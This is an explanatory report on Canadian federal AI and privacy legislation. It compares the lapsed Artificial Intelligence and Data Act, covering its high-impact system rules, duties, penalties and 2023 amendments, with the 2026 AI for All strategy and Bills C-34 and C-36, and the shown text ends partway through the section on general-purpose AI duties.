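# Canada's AI for All legislative agenda compared with the lapsed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

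## How Canada makes federal law on AI and privacy

In June 2022 the Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), a general law that would have placed duties on the companies behind riskier AI systems. AIDA was part of Bill C-27, along with a new private-sector privacy law and a privacy tribunal, and it lapsed when the bill died in January 2025. On 4 June 2026 the government released AI for All, a national AI strategy that promises legislation on privacy and online safety instead of a general AI law. It then introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June, which would regulate social media and chatbots, and Bill C-36 on 15 June, which would replace the federal privacy law. Bill C-36 also aims to curb surveillance pricing, in which a seller uses a customer's personal information to set the price that customer sees.

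The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes C-36 as the narrower bill and says the separation of privacy from AI was deliberate. This report therefore compares one broad bill that failed with a policy document supported by two narrower bills. As of early December 2026, none of these texts is law. Companies that use personal data in Canada are still subject to a federal privacy statute from 2000.

### Strategies, bills, acts and regulations

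A strategy is a statement of what a government intends. It is not legally binding, and the government can replace it by publishing another one. A bill is a proposed law and is not binding either. It becomes an act once the elected House of Commons and the appointed Senate have passed the same text and the Governor General, who represents the monarch, has approved it. One bill can create several acts. For example, C-34, whose short title is the Safe Social Media Act, would create both a Digital Safety Act and a Digital Safety Commission of Canada Act, according to the Parliament of Canada's *C-34* page.

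A regulation is a detailed rule that the cabinet or an agency writes under a power in an act. It binds people just as the act does, but members of Parliament (MPs) do not vote on it. Work on regulations can continue while Parliament is shut, as Mondaq's *Parliament is prorogued* points out.

Canadian digital bills tend to leave their key terms to regulations. AIDA, for example, would have required companies to assess their "high-impact systems" but let the cabinet decide later what those were. Until the cabinet decided, no company could have told whether it had such a system, and no regulator could have penalised a company for failing to assess one.

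C-34 has drawn the same complaint. Michael Geist (2026), a University of Ottawa law professor and frequent critic of the bill, told a House committee in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* that C-34 leaves 50 key decisions for later, 19 to the cabinet and 31 to a regulator that does not exist yet. Someone else might count differently, but the open decisions on his list are major, such as which platforms the bill covers and what design features they must build to protect children.

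One argument for leaving details to regulations is that a cabinet can update them much faster than Parliament can amend an act, which helps when the technology changes every few months. One MP argued in October that settling every issue in the text would have produced a bill of 1,500 pages, a figure that Geist, in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), finds implausible. The drawback is that the rules take longer to arrive. In the same debate, the Conservative MP Jacob Mantle cited the government's own estimate that the new regulator would need 12 to 18 months, or longer, before it could issue rules or guidance.

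An act can still take effect before all its rules are written, though. C-34 would bar people under 16 from holding social media accounts until the platform wins an exemption from the regulator. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) warns that the ban could start before the regulator is operating. The ban would apply as soon as the cabinet had decided which platforms it covers, but exemptions would have to wait for the regulator. It therefore helps to check which parts of a provision are in the act and which still have to be written.

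### The stages of a bill

C-27, C-34 and C-36 all started in the House of Commons, whose *Legislative Process* describes the steps that follow. A minister gives 48 hours' notice and then introduces the bill at first reading, which involves no debate and mainly makes the text public. At second reading, MPs debate the bill's general principle and vote on it, without changing the wording.

If the bill passes second reading, it goes to a committee of MPs, which hears witnesses and then works through the text clause by clause. Most of the serious rewriting happens at this stage. The committee's amendments must stay within the principle the House has just approved, so it could not, for instance, turn C-34 into a general AI act. A minister who wants to allow broader amendments can send a bill to committee before second reading.

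The bill then returns to the full House for report stage, where MPs can propose further amendments, although the Speaker normally refuses any that the committee considered or could have considered. Third reading is the House's final vote on the bill. The three readings must fall on different days unless all parties agree otherwise.

The Senate follows much the same steps. If it amends a bill, the two chambers exchange messages until they agree on identical wording, and in practice the Senate usually gives way. *I Obviously Believe It Can* (Geist, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the Senate passed Bill C-22, on lawful access (the authorities' access to private data), by 58 votes to 6, with three abstentions. The bill had to return to the House because senators had made modest amendments.

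A bill becomes an act when it receives royal assent, the Governor General's approval. The act comes into force the same day unless its text names a later date or lets the Governor in Council (in practice, the cabinet) choose one. The delay can be long. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) puts the likely start of C-36 at about 2030, apparently based on an estimate by Geist. Canada's next fixed election date is in October 2029, so on that timetable voters would elect another Parliament before the new privacy rules took effect.

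C-34 is at the committee stage. After the October debate, the House sent it to the heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November. By 5 December, one day of testimony remained, and amendments were to follow in the new year. The governing Liberals hold a majority, and MediaPolicy.ca expects the responsible minister, Marc Miller, to decide whether any opposition amendment is taken seriously.

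At last report, C-36 was at an earlier stage. It reached the second-reading stage in June but was not debated before the summer break. On 19 September, in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, Rijo (2026) still expected the bill's fate to be decided in the autumn sitting.

### How bills die without a vote

Most bills that fail in Canada are not voted down. They run out of time. Prorogation ends a session of Parliament, and the Governor General orders it on the prime minister's advice. Under the rules in *The Parliamentary Cycle*, from the House of Commons' procedure manual, prorogation "entirely terminate[s]" any government bill that lacks royal assent, and the government must introduce it again as if it had never existed. There is an escape. The House can revive a bill at the stage it had reached, either by unanimous consent or by passing a motion after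 notice and debate. (Bills from MPs outside the government have mostly survived prorogation since 2003, but none of the bills compared here is of that kind.)

Dissolution ends the Parliament itself, triggers a general election, and cancels everything on the Order Paper, the House's list of pending business.

Bill C-27 died on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Governor General Mary Simon prorogued Parliament. The Wire Report's *Four cyber bills dead on the order paper as Parliament prorogued* (2025) recorded that the prorogation ended several digital bills. CTV News' *With the House of Commons prorogued* noted that the opposition parties could in theory help to restore the lost bills, but that they were busy trying to bring the government down. Parliament was due to return on 24 March, but Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, called an election the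 day before, which dissolved Parliament before it could revive C-27.

C-34 and C-36 run the same risk in principle. A majority makes it hard for the opposition to force an election, but a prime minister can ask for prorogation at any time.

### PIPEDA and the missing fines

The statute still in force is the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA). Parliament passed it in 2000, and it took effect in stages between 2001 and 2004. It governs how private organisations collect, use and disclose information about identifiable people during commercial activity. A schedule to the act sets out ten "fair information principles". Companies normally need a person's consent to use their data, and they may use it only for appropriate purposes. PIPEDA has no rules specific to AI, so it applies in the same way whether a company puts customer records into an AI system or a spreadsheet.

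PIPEDA covers workers much less broadly, protecting employees' information only at federally regulated employers, such as banks and airlines. Hicks Morley's *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) finds that the proposed replacement has a similar scope.

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada oversees the act. The Commissioner takes complaints from the public and can also initiate them, as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *PIPEDA legislation and related regulations* explains. Enforcement is the weak point. According to the legal blog privacylawyer.ca, the Commissioner works mainly as an ombudsman who investigates, issues findings, encourages the company to comply and can publicly embarrass it if it refuses. The Commissioner cannot order changes or impose fines. The law firm Constangy says the remaining options are to apply to the Federal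 Court or refer the matter to the Attorney General for prosecution. The court can order a company to correct its practices and can award damages, but this requires a second proceeding after the first has finished.

Parliament borrowed this model from the older Privacy Act, which covers the federal government's own records. It suits a dispute between one customer and one company over one file, but it does little to deter a company that has millions of users and depends on the disputed practice for revenue. Doubts about the model date back to at least May 2012, when a speaker at a committee meeting suggested that MPs might want to study the Commissioner's compliance powers at the law's next review (openparliament.ca, 2012).

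The government has since introduced three bills to replace PIPEDA's privacy rules: C-11 in November 2020, C-27 in June 2022 and C-36 in June 2026. Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) counts the latest as the third attempt in six years. The missing fines were one motive, but the statute is also a quarter of a century old and outdated in other ways. All three bills included substantial penalties, and the harder question has been who should impose them. Under C-11 and C-27, the Commissioner would have gained the power to issue orders, while a new tribunal would have decided on any fines he recommended, as he told MPs in December 2024 (openparliament.ca, 2024).

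C-36 drops the tribunal. According to a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG, it also moves oversight of private-sector privacy from the Commissioner to a new Commission, with fines of up to $10 million or 3% of gross global revenue. The Commission would also enforce C-34, so both 2026 bills depend on a regulator that does not yet exist.

### What Ottawa can and cannot regulate

Canada's constitution divides lawmaking by subject, and its 1867 list of subjects includes neither privacy nor AI. The federal Parliament can legislate on trade and commerce, criminal law, and certain industries such as banking and telecommunications. The provinces can legislate on "property and civil rights", which covers most contracts, employment and consumer protection. Courts have read the federal trade power as covering trade across borders and rules for the economy as a whole, but not the ordinary regulation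 of one trade inside one province. This is why PIPEDA applies to commercial activity, and why AIDA tied its main duties to international and interprovincial trade.

Federal and provincial privacy laws overlap. If the federal cabinet accepts a province's law as "substantially similar", organisations there can follow the provincial law for what they do within the province. Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia have such laws, so a shop in Montreal follows Quebec's statute when it handles customer data, while a shop in Toronto follows PIPEDA, the federal law. Gowling WLG reports that C-36 would keep this arrangement.

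Provinces regulate the employers of the great majority of Canadians, so a federal privacy act can cover a bank's use of software to rank its own staff but not a supermarket's. Consumer protection is also mostly provincial, although the federal government regulates misleading advertising and anti-competitive conduct through the Competition Act. A province could legislate against surveillance pricing without waiting for C-36.

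At the heritage committee, Charlotte Moore Hepburn, a doctor at Toronto's children's hospital, urged MPs to pair C-34 with education about the online world and better access to mental health care for young people. According to MediaPolicy.ca, the proposal would probably fail because education and health care are provincial responsibilities.

### Main events, June 2022 to December 2026

- 16 June 2022: The government introduces Bill C-27, which contains AIDA.
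- 24 April 2023: C-27 passes second reading and goes to the House industry committee.
- 28 November 2023: The industry minister sends the committee the text of proposed amendments to AIDA.
- 6 January 2025: Prorogation ends C-27, and AIDA with it.
- 23 March 2025: Prime Minister Carney calls an election for 28 April.
- 26 May 2025: The new Parliament opens.
- 4 June 2026: The government releases AI for All.
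- 10 June 2026: The government introduces Bill C-34.
- 15 June 2026: The government introduces Bill C-36.
- 19 September 2026: C-36 still awaits its second-reading debate, two days before the House is due back.
- Late October 2026: MPs debate C-34 at second reading.
- 5 November 2026: C-34 is before the heritage committee, which has approved a plan for hearings.
- 1 December 2026: Miller and Geist testify on C-34.
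- 5 December 2026: One day of testimony on C-34 remains, with amendments due in the new year.

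## What the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act proposed in 2022

AIDA was the new part of Bill C-27. The privacy act and the tribunal came, with changes, from Bill C-11, which contained no AI act and had died in August 2021. The Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022) describes how AIDA's 41 sections worked. Most regulated AI in the private sector, three near the end dealt with criminal offences, and the final section let the cabinet choose when the act would take effect.

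The government explained its thinking most fully in a companion document to the bill, published in March 2023 by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the ministry in charge (archived by AGORA as *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*). The government accepted that human rights, product safety and criminal law already applied to many uses of AI. But someone turned down by a biased system might never find out, and so would never complain. Many sensitive uses also had no sector regulator. AIDA was meant to make companies look for such problems before their systems went into use.

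### Activities and persons covered

AIDA defined an AI system as technology that works at least partly on its own and processes data about human activities to generate content or make decisions, recommendations or predictions. *Canada’s Proposed Private Sector Artificial Intelligence Legislation Under Bill C-27*, a page by the law firm AHBL, reproduces the 2022 definition, which named genetic algorithms, neural networks and machine learning, then added "or another technique". The definition therefore depended less on the method than on the kind of data, and a model that looked for ore in seismic readings was arguably outside the act.

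Part 1 of the act applied to "regulated activities", which it limited to activities carried out in the course of international or interprovincial trade. These included processing or supplying data about human activities to design, develop or use an AI system. They also included designing or developing a system, making it available for use, and managing its operations.

Under the text in *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023), anyone who designed, developed, supplied or managed a system was "responsible" for it, so one product could have several responsible businesses. If a Toronto firm built résumé-screening software and sold it to employers across Canada, the firm would be responsible because it designed and supplied the software. A retail chain that ran the software would also be responsible because it managed the operations. A broker that only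 sold the training data would not be responsible for the system, but it would still be carrying out a regulated activity and would have duties on anonymized data and record-keeping.

AIDA would have covered a retail chain's hiring software because it would have regulated trade in such software. PIPEDA, the federal private-sector privacy law, leaves the chain's job applicants to the provinces. A single shop that built its own hiring tool and used it in only one province would probably have fallen outside AIDA.

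The government wrote in AIDA's companion document that research was not in itself a regulated activity, and that publishing an open-source model did not count as making a system available, because a model alone is not a complete system. In its example, a university researcher publishes a model and has no duties under AIDA. Firm A trains the model on its own data and sells the result as a high-impact system, so it must meet the requirements for developing and supplying one. Firm B buys and operates the system. If the system harms someone, Firm B is liable only if it neglected its duties as the operator.

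Sections 8, 9 and 12 of the act gave the same duties to everyone responsible for a high-impact system, and only the publication duty in section 11 distinguished suppliers from operators. Read literally, the act required a designer that had sold its system to keep monitoring the system's safeguards, even if it could no longer see how customers used the system. Sookman (2023), a technology lawyer at McCarthy Tétrault, asked whether the act put "impractical responsibilities" on the people who design and develop AI. The government answered that regulations would match each firm's duties to its influence over the risk. That may well have worked, but MPs could not verify it from the bill.

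### Deciding whether a system was high-impact

Section 7 required everyone responsible for an AI system to assess whether it was high-impact. The 2022 text defined such a system as one that "meets the criteria for a high-impact system that are established in regulations". In the House, Green MP Elizabeth May complained of "a great deal of tautology" and asked when MPs would know what the bill meant (openparliament.ca).

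The Toronto firm would first have confirmed that its software was an AI system and that it sold the software across provincial borders. It would then have compared the software with the criteria in the regulations and recorded the reasons for its conclusion. If the software met the criteria, the firm would have taken on the duties for high-impact systems. If not, it would have kept its reasons on file in case the minister asked for them. Nobody would have had to approve the classification in advance, and a firm that got it wrong could have breached every duty that followed.

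The companion document listed seven factors that the government expected to consider when it wrote the criteria:

- evidence of risks to health, safety or human rights, from both intended and unintended uses
- how severe the harm could be
- the scale of use
- harm that had already happened
- whether people could reasonably opt out
- imbalances of economic or social circumstances, or the age of the people affected
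- how well another law already dealt with the risk

It also gave four examples of systems of interest: systems that screen people for jobs or services such as credit; biometric systems that identify people or infer things about them; systems that influence behaviour at scale, such as online content recommenders; and systems critical to health and safety, such as self-driving software and hospital triage. The résumé software would almost certainly have qualified. Other cases, such as a spam filter that operates at enormous scale but usually has trivial consequences, were harder to classify because the factors had no weights or thresholds. The list was not law, and a later cabinet could have ignored it.

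The government left the criteria open so that it could define the systems precisely, stay compatible with the European Union's AI Act (then still a draft) and update the rules as the technology changed. The last reason has some merit, because OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after the government introduced the bill, and a list fixed in June 2022 might not have covered it.

In *Regulating AI in Canada*, Scassa (2023), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, found the bill hard to understand fully because it left so many obligations, and the definition of "high-impact", to regulations. After the companion document appeared, Sookman (2023), in *AIDA companion document overview and questions*, called it an "information and marketing document" that did not answer the fundamental criticisms. He wrote that people were uneasy that AIDA was "nothing but a shell of a bill".

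ISED's web page about the bill, *Voluntary code*, described AIDA as a framework that detailed regulations would complete. The act could have stayed flexible without leaving the definition empty, by listing some classes of system and letting the cabinet add more. The minister proposed such a list in November 2023, but the bill still relied on regulations. In evidence published in French, a witness at a parliamentary committee counted at least 70 references to future regulations in the 20 pages of AIDA's latest version.

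### The duties

Section 6 would have required anyone who used or supplied anonymized data (data altered so that it no longer identifies anyone) in a regulated activity to establish measures for how they anonymized, used and managed it. The law firm BLG (2022) points out that this duty would have applied to all AI systems, including low-risk ones. The rule made sense because privacy law generally stops applying to data that identifies nobody, especially since poorly anonymized records can sometimes be traced back to people.

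The main duty, in section 8, would have required those responsible for a high-impact system to establish measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or biased output from its use. The Toronto firm might have tested whether its software scored women below equally qualified men, and retrained it if so. Section 9 would have required them to monitor whether people were following the measures and whether the measures worked.

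Neither section specified which tests to run or how much remaining risk was acceptable. In the companion document, the government suggested checking datasets for bias, building in human oversight and logging a system's output. It also listed principles to guide the later rules, including transparency, fairness, safety and robustness, but these were not in the bill. Sookman complained to MPs in November 2023 that AIDA had no guiding principles for regulating AI systems, according to Tech Newsday's *Proposed Canadian AI law ‘fundamentally flawed,’ Parliament told* (2023).

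Section 10 would have required everyone who carried out a regulated activity to keep records describing their measures in general terms and giving the reasons for their section 7 assessment. They would also have had to keep any further records that the regulations required.

Section 11 dealt with what the public could see. A supplier of a high-impact system had to publish a plain-language description on a website, covering the system's intended use, the content it was supposed to generate and the decisions, recommendations or predictions it was supposed to make. An operator had to publish the same information about what the system did in practice. Both also had to describe their mitigation measures, as Shibley Righton's *Canada Proposes Artificial Intelligence Legislation* notes. This could have helped journalists and researchers more than the people affected. Section 11 did not oblige anyone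 to tell a rejected applicant that software had scored their résumé. (The CPPA, in the same bill, had separate rules on explaining automated decisions to individuals.)

Section 12 required those responsible for a high-impact system to notify the minister as soon as feasible if its use caused, or was likely to cause, "material harm", a term the cabinet was also to define.

On its page about the bill, ISED promised that riskier systems would carry more obligations. The 2022 text had only two levels, high-impact systems and everything else, so regulations would have had to set any finer scale. AIDA also did not ban any type of system outright. Charland and colleagues note that the European proposal did ban systems whose risk it treated as unacceptable.

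### Harm and biased output

AIDA defined harm as physical or psychological injury, property damage or financial loss suffered by an individual. The definition excluded a company's losses. It also excluded damage to an election, a public institution or a river, unless particular people were also hurt or lost money. If fake videos led thousands of voters to distrust an election result, it would have been difficult to identify one person who had suffered harm as the act defined it.

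In the companion document, the government argued that harm across a whole group would count as more severe, and that children and other vulnerable people might need specific protection. It also pointed to the duty to check for bias. Human rights law mostly relies on individual complaints, whereas AIDA would have made companies look for discrimination in advance, which could protect a whole community. This addresses discrimination well, but not harms to society that injure no one in particular. Even for recommendation systems, which the government said could influence behaviour and expression on a large scale, the potential harms it named were to psychological and physical health.

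The proposed Act defined "biased output" as content, decisions, recommendations or predictions that treated an individual adversely, "directly or indirectly and without justification", on a ground listed in the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as race, sex, age or disability. A combination of grounds also counted, so a company could not have defended a system that disadvantaged older women by showing that it treated older men and younger women fairly. The definition exempted output whose purpose and effect were to reduce a group's disadvantage, such as recommendations of candidates for a disability hiring programme.

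The word "indirectly" covered proxies for prohibited grounds. A postal code is not a prohibited ground, but software that marked down certain postal codes might in effect mark down a racial group. "Justification" was harder to interpret, and the act did not define it. The government gave the example of credit, where income often correlates with race and gender but is relevant to whether someone can repay a loan. In its view, a lender could use income, but the difference in treatment would no longer be justified if the system amplified the underlying correlation or produced unfair results for particular people. The government did not specify how much amplification would make the treatment unjustified.

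Biased output also triggered fewer duties than harm did. A company had to mitigate the risk of either, and the minister could demand additional records over either. But the duty to notify the minister and the power to stop a system applied only to harm. If the Toronto firm found that its software ranked older applicants lower, it had to deal with the bias, but had to report it only if the bias was causing, or was likely to cause, material harm, such as lost income.

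### Government and defence exclusions

AIDA would not have applied to federal government institutions, as the Privacy Act defines them. A federal department could have used AI to sort visa or benefit applications without any duties under the act, while a bank that used similar software on loan applications might have had to meet all of the act's requirements.

Another exclusion covered products, services and activities under the direction or control of the defence minister, the head of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the head of the Communications Security Establishment. Business Law Today's *Canada’s First AI Act Proposed* likens the Communications Security Establishment to the US National Security Agency. Because the exclusion covered products, it could exempt a private contractor's system if one of those officials directed or controlled it. The cabinet could add the heads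 of other federal or provincial departments and agencies by regulation, without going back to Parliament.

Sookman questioned whether AIDA failed to protect the public by exempting the public sector. The exemption may partly be explained by AIDA's basis in the trade power, which is an awkward way to regulate a department's own decisions. But visa applicants, for example, have to deal with the government, and the government had listed the inability to opt out as a sign that a system was high-impact.

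### Audits, orders and the commissioner

The minister could order a company to hand over its general records at any time. To obtain the additional records on a high-impact system, the minister needed reasonable grounds to believe that its use could result in harm or biased output.

If the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken any of sections 6 to 12, or an order to produce records, the minister could order it to audit itself or hire an independent auditor. Either way, the auditor had to meet qualifications set by regulation, the company paid for the audit, and the minister received the report. The minister could then order the company to take specific measures in response.

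The minister could, without an audit, order a company to stop using or supplying a high-impact system if there were reasonable grounds to believe that it created "a serious risk of imminent harm". That test suits a fault in self-driving software better than slow damage, such as a credit model that shuts a neighbourhood out of borrowing over time. The power also applied only to high-impact systems, so the minister could not have used it before the cabinet wrote the criteria for which systems were high-impact.

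The minister could file most of these orders in the Federal Court, which could then enforce them as its own. The minister could also publish information about violations, and about a dangerous system if publication was essential to prevent imminent harm. Neither kind of notice could include confidential business information, but the minister could share that information with other regulators, such as the Privacy Commissioner, under certain conditions.

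The bill gave all these powers to a cabinet minister, by default the industry minister. Section 33 allowed, but did not require, the minister to designate a senior official of the ministry as Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner and to delegate to that official any power except the power to make regulations. The Privacy Commissioner, by contrast, is an officer of Parliament and does not answer to a minister.

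The ministry that would have enforced AIDA also promotes the AI industry. The companion document mentions $568 million in federal money for AI research, talent and standards under an earlier national strategy. A minister might have had to shut down a company's main product months after celebrating its growth. Sookman told the House industry committee that AIDA gave a cabinet minister so much power that it was "an affront to Parliament", Tech Newsday reported. McCarthy Tétrault, the law firm where Sookman is a partner, also drew attention to the commissioner's place inside the ministry, so the two criticisms are not independent.

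The government replied that AI regulation was new and would change quickly, so enforcement decisions would affect policy and the two should stay close in the early years. It added that writing the commissioner's role into the act would separate the role from the ministry's other work. However, an independent agency can also pass on what a new regulator learns that policymakers need to know, and the government did not explain why the minister had to make the final decision.

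### Fines and prison terms

AIDA had three kinds of sanction. The mildest was the administrative monetary penalty, which a regulator can impose without a prosecution. The act set no amounts for these penalties but let the cabinet create a scheme for them by regulation. The government said it would do so only once the industry and the rules had "sufficiently matured", and it planned to focus on education and voluntary compliance in the early years.

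A company would have committed a regulatory offence if it broke any of sections 6 to 12, or if it obstructed or misled the minister or an independent auditor. It could have defended itself by showing that it had exercised due diligence. No individual could have gone to prison for these offences.

The most serious offences, in sections 38 and 39, would have applied to all AI systems, not only high-impact ones. It would have been a crime to possess personal information for building or using an AI system while knowing or believing that the information was obtained through an offence. The government's example was training a system on data from a breach. It would also have been a crime to make a system available, without lawful excuse, while knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm to someone or substantial damage to their property, or being reckless about that risk. A third offence was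 making a system available with intent to defraud the public and cause an individual substantial economic loss. The second and third offences would have applied only if the harm, damage or loss occurred.

Charland and colleagues give the following maximum penalties. Indictment is the procedure for more serious cases, and summary conviction is the simpler procedure. For organisations, the maximum is the greater of the two figures. Revenue means gross global revenue in the financial year before sentencing.

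| Offence | Procedure | Organisation | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of sections 6 to 12, or obstruction | Indictment | $10 million or 3% of revenue | Fine at the court's discretion |
| Breach of sections 6 to 12, or obstruction | Summary conviction | $5 million or 2% of revenue | $50,000 |
| Sections 38 and 39 | Indictment | $25 million or 5% of revenue | Fine at the court's discretion, five years less a day in prison, or both |
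| Sections 38 and 39 | Summary conviction | $20 million or 4% of revenue | $100,000, two years less a day in prison, or both |

A company with $1 billion in revenue could therefore have been fined up to $30 million for failing to assess its risks, and up to $50 million for a crime under section 38 or 39. For smaller firms, the fixed amounts were the limit, so a company with $50 million in revenue could have been fined up to $10 million, a fifth of its revenue, for the regulatory offence. Courts rarely impose the maximum fine.

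Sookman asked whether this regime was "disproportionate and overlapping". The act stopped the authorities from treating the same conduct as both an administrative violation and an offence, but there was some overlap with the CPPA. A company that trained a system on stolen personal data might have broken both laws, and the CPPA's highest fines were the same $25 million or 5%. On proportion, the government promised that administrative penalties would take account of a firm's size. It also stressed that the minister would have no say in prosecutions. The Public Prosecution Service of Canada would decide whether to prosecute, and for the most serious offences it would have to prove a guilty state of mind.

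### Consultation and the timetable

Critics also objected to how the government had prepared the bill. McCarthy Tétrault wrote that the government had introduced AIDA without first consulting the public or industry. Mondaq's *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* recalls that many people were surprised to find AIDA in what was mainly a privacy bill. The government's 2018 consultation on digital policy had produced a set of general principles, the Digital Charter, but no draft AI law. The companion document cites a survey in which 71% of respondents thought AI could be trusted if public authorities regulated it. This suggests that people wanted some regulation, but not necessarily AIDA.

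The government's main reply was that consultation would come later. After royal assent, it allowed six months to consult on regulations, twelve to draft them, three to consult on the drafts and three to bring them into force. Because this would take two years, it expected AIDA to take effect no earlier than 2025. It planned to ask the public, among other questions, which types of system should count as high-impact, so MPs would have to pass the act before that was decided.

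The Responsible AI Institute's *Canada’s Clarification of the Proposed AI and Data Act* called the companion document a welcome step and supported ISED's leadership, while recognising that more details would follow. Gowling WLG's *Proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, which dates the document to 13 March 2023, credited it with "important insight and clarity".

Scassa was less patient. National Magazine's *Canada mustn't rush into legislating AI* reports that, at a Canadian Bar Association symposium, she accused Ottawa of "making law on the fly" and compared the government's agility to that of someone falling off a cliff. The academic article *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* blames gaps in the drafting for the criticism, the delays and AIDA's eventual failure. The gaps clearly gave opponents plenty to criticize, but prorogation ended the bill, and it also ended bills without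 such problems.

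## The 2023 amendments and the end of the bill

On 26 September 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, told the House industry committee that the government wanted to amend both the privacy act and AIDA, but he did not bring the wording. Two days later a Conservative MP moved that the committee order Champagne to hand over the amendments, according to openparliament.ca, and the committee agreed.

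Champagne first answered with a letter on 3 October that only outlined the changes. Data Protection Report, which dates the letter to 5 October, lists five areas of change to AIDA: classes of high-impact system, duties for general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, a division of duties among companies, a stronger commissioner, and closer alignment with the European Union's AI Act. The Conservative MP Rick Perkins asked, "How will a witness testify if we can't see the legal wording?", as quoted in IT World Canada's *Opposition still demands full wording of planned federal privacy, AI laws*. On 20 October Champagne sent draft changes to the privacy act, which would have recognised privacy as a fundamental right and given more weight to minors' interests. The AIDA text followed on 28 November. According to the dates in Mondaq's *Bill C-27 timeline of developments*, the committee had by then been hearing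 outside witnesses for four weeks, although it had agreed to wait for the AIDA wording until its hearings turned to AIDA.

The November package contained a letter, a guide and draft motions from the minister's department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023). The motions would have replaced most of AIDA's duties, but they had no force unless the committee voted for them. Champagne wrote that the most consistent request from MPs and outside groups was for more clarity.

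### Seven classes of high-impact system

Instead of leaving "high-impact system" to regulations, the new text put a list in a schedule to the act. A system would have been high-impact if at least one of its intended uses could reasonably be said to fall within one of these classes:

1. "determinations in respect of employment", including recruitment, referral, hiring, pay, promotion, training, apprenticeship, transfer and termination
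2. decisions on whether to provide services to an individual, on "the type or cost of services to be provided", and on which individuals to serve first
3. processing biometric information to identify someone (except to authenticate a person who has consented) or to assess their "behaviour or state of mind"
4. moderating content on "an online communications platform, including a search engine or social media service", or deciding which content to show first
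5. "health care or emergency services", except uses that already count as human medical devices under the Food and Drugs Act
6. use by "a court or administrative body" to decide something about an individual who is a party to its proceedings
7. helping a peace officer "in the exercise and performance of their law enforcement powers, duties and functions"

The Toronto firm could now have learned from the act that its résumé-screening software fell in the first class. The cabinet could still have added, changed or deleted classes without a vote in Parliament, but it would have had to consider the severity of the effects on individuals and society, the circumstances of the people affected, and whether another law already covered the use.

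The second class was the most relevant to the later debate about surveillance pricing. It would probably have covered AI that set a person's insurance premium or taxi fare, but not AI that priced groceries or shoes, because the class was limited to services. A company would have had to identify and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, but it could still have set personalised prices. The government's concern with this class was discrimination, such as lenders refusing to serve certain neighbourhoods.

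AIDA exempted federal institutions, but Classes 6 and 7 were aimed at suppliers. A company selling facial recognition software to a federal police force would have had duties under the act, but the force would not.

The fourth class was the most political. The government wrote that biased moderation could silence minority groups and that recommendation algorithms could harm children. In evidence on openparliament.ca, a Conservative critic cited a different purpose. The ministry's top official, Simon Kennedy, had reportedly told business leaders on 7 November 2023 that the provision was meant to tackle online misinformation. The critic called the amendments very vague and objected to the power they gave the ministry. AIDA still defined harm as harm to an individual, so the duty to reduce risks would not have suited misinformation well. But the draft also required companies to take "all measures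 prescribed by regulation", which the cabinet could have used to require much more.

### Splitting the duties among companies

Developers had complained that the 2022 text made them responsible for what happened after a sale. The amendments dropped the idea of a "person responsible" for a system and gave each company duties that matched its role.

Suppose that the Toronto firm built its software on a machine learning model from another company. That company would have had to establish measures for the data it used in development, address the risk of biased output, and give its customers a model card, a document describing the model. The Toronto firm would have been the one to make the finished system available. Before doing so it would have had to:

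- assess the effects of the intended use and of any other reasonably foreseeable use
- take steps against harm and biased output, and test whether they worked
- build in features that let humans oversee the system
- make sure that the software performed reliably, even in unusual conditions
- write an operating manual

As the party managing the software's operations, the retail chain would have had to assign people to oversee the software, test its own safeguards, collect feedback from users and publish a plain-language description of how it used the software.

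Each company would also have had some responsibility for the steps before its own. If the retail chain had reasonable grounds to believe that the Toronto firm had skipped its tests, the chain would have had to ensure that someone did them. This would have helped where the earlier company was outside the reach of Canadian law, but it could also have left a shop trying to repair software it could not inspect.

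The amendments also replaced the duty to notify the minister of "material harm". Under the new text, an operator had to investigate if it suspected that its system had caused "serious harm" or that its safeguards against such harm were failing. If the suspicion was right, the operator had to report to the commissioner and shut the system down until it had fixed the safeguards. The government gave death and bodily harm as examples of serious harm, and wanted near misses reported as well. The new rules required more of operators, but only for more serious harm. An employer that found its software marking down older applicants would have had to deal with the bias, but might never have had to report it.

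Austin and colleagues compare the old and new wording and show that the amendments removed the duty on anonymized data. The definition of an AI system no longer mentioned data about human activities, so it would have included a model that looked for ore in seismic readings. But the duties would have started only when a company put a system or model on the market or into use, so they would not have covered research and development.

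Anyone who supplied or operated a high-impact or general-purpose system would also have needed a written accountability framework. It had to set out roles and reporting lines, policies on risk and data, and staff training. An operator's framework also had to explain how employees should report serious harm. A company could scale its framework to its size and to the risks of its system.

### General-purpose AI systems

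The 2022 bill had no rules for general-purpose AI. The amendments defined a general-purpose system as one designed for use, or for adaptation, in many fields and for many purposes, including some not contemplated during development. The definition had no threshold for size or capability. The cabinet could have set different rules for different categories, but the amended bill itself set the same duties for a small model as for the largest one.

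Many of those duties resembled the ones for high-impact systems. The main differences were these:

| Duty | General-purpose system | High-impact system |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment of compliance before release | Yes | No |
| Best efforts to make AI output identifiable | Yes, for text, images, audio and video | No |
| Explicit reliability and robustness requirement | No | Yes |
| Operating manual | No | Yes |
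| Plain-language description | From the supplier | From the operator |
| Channel for user feedback | No | Yes |

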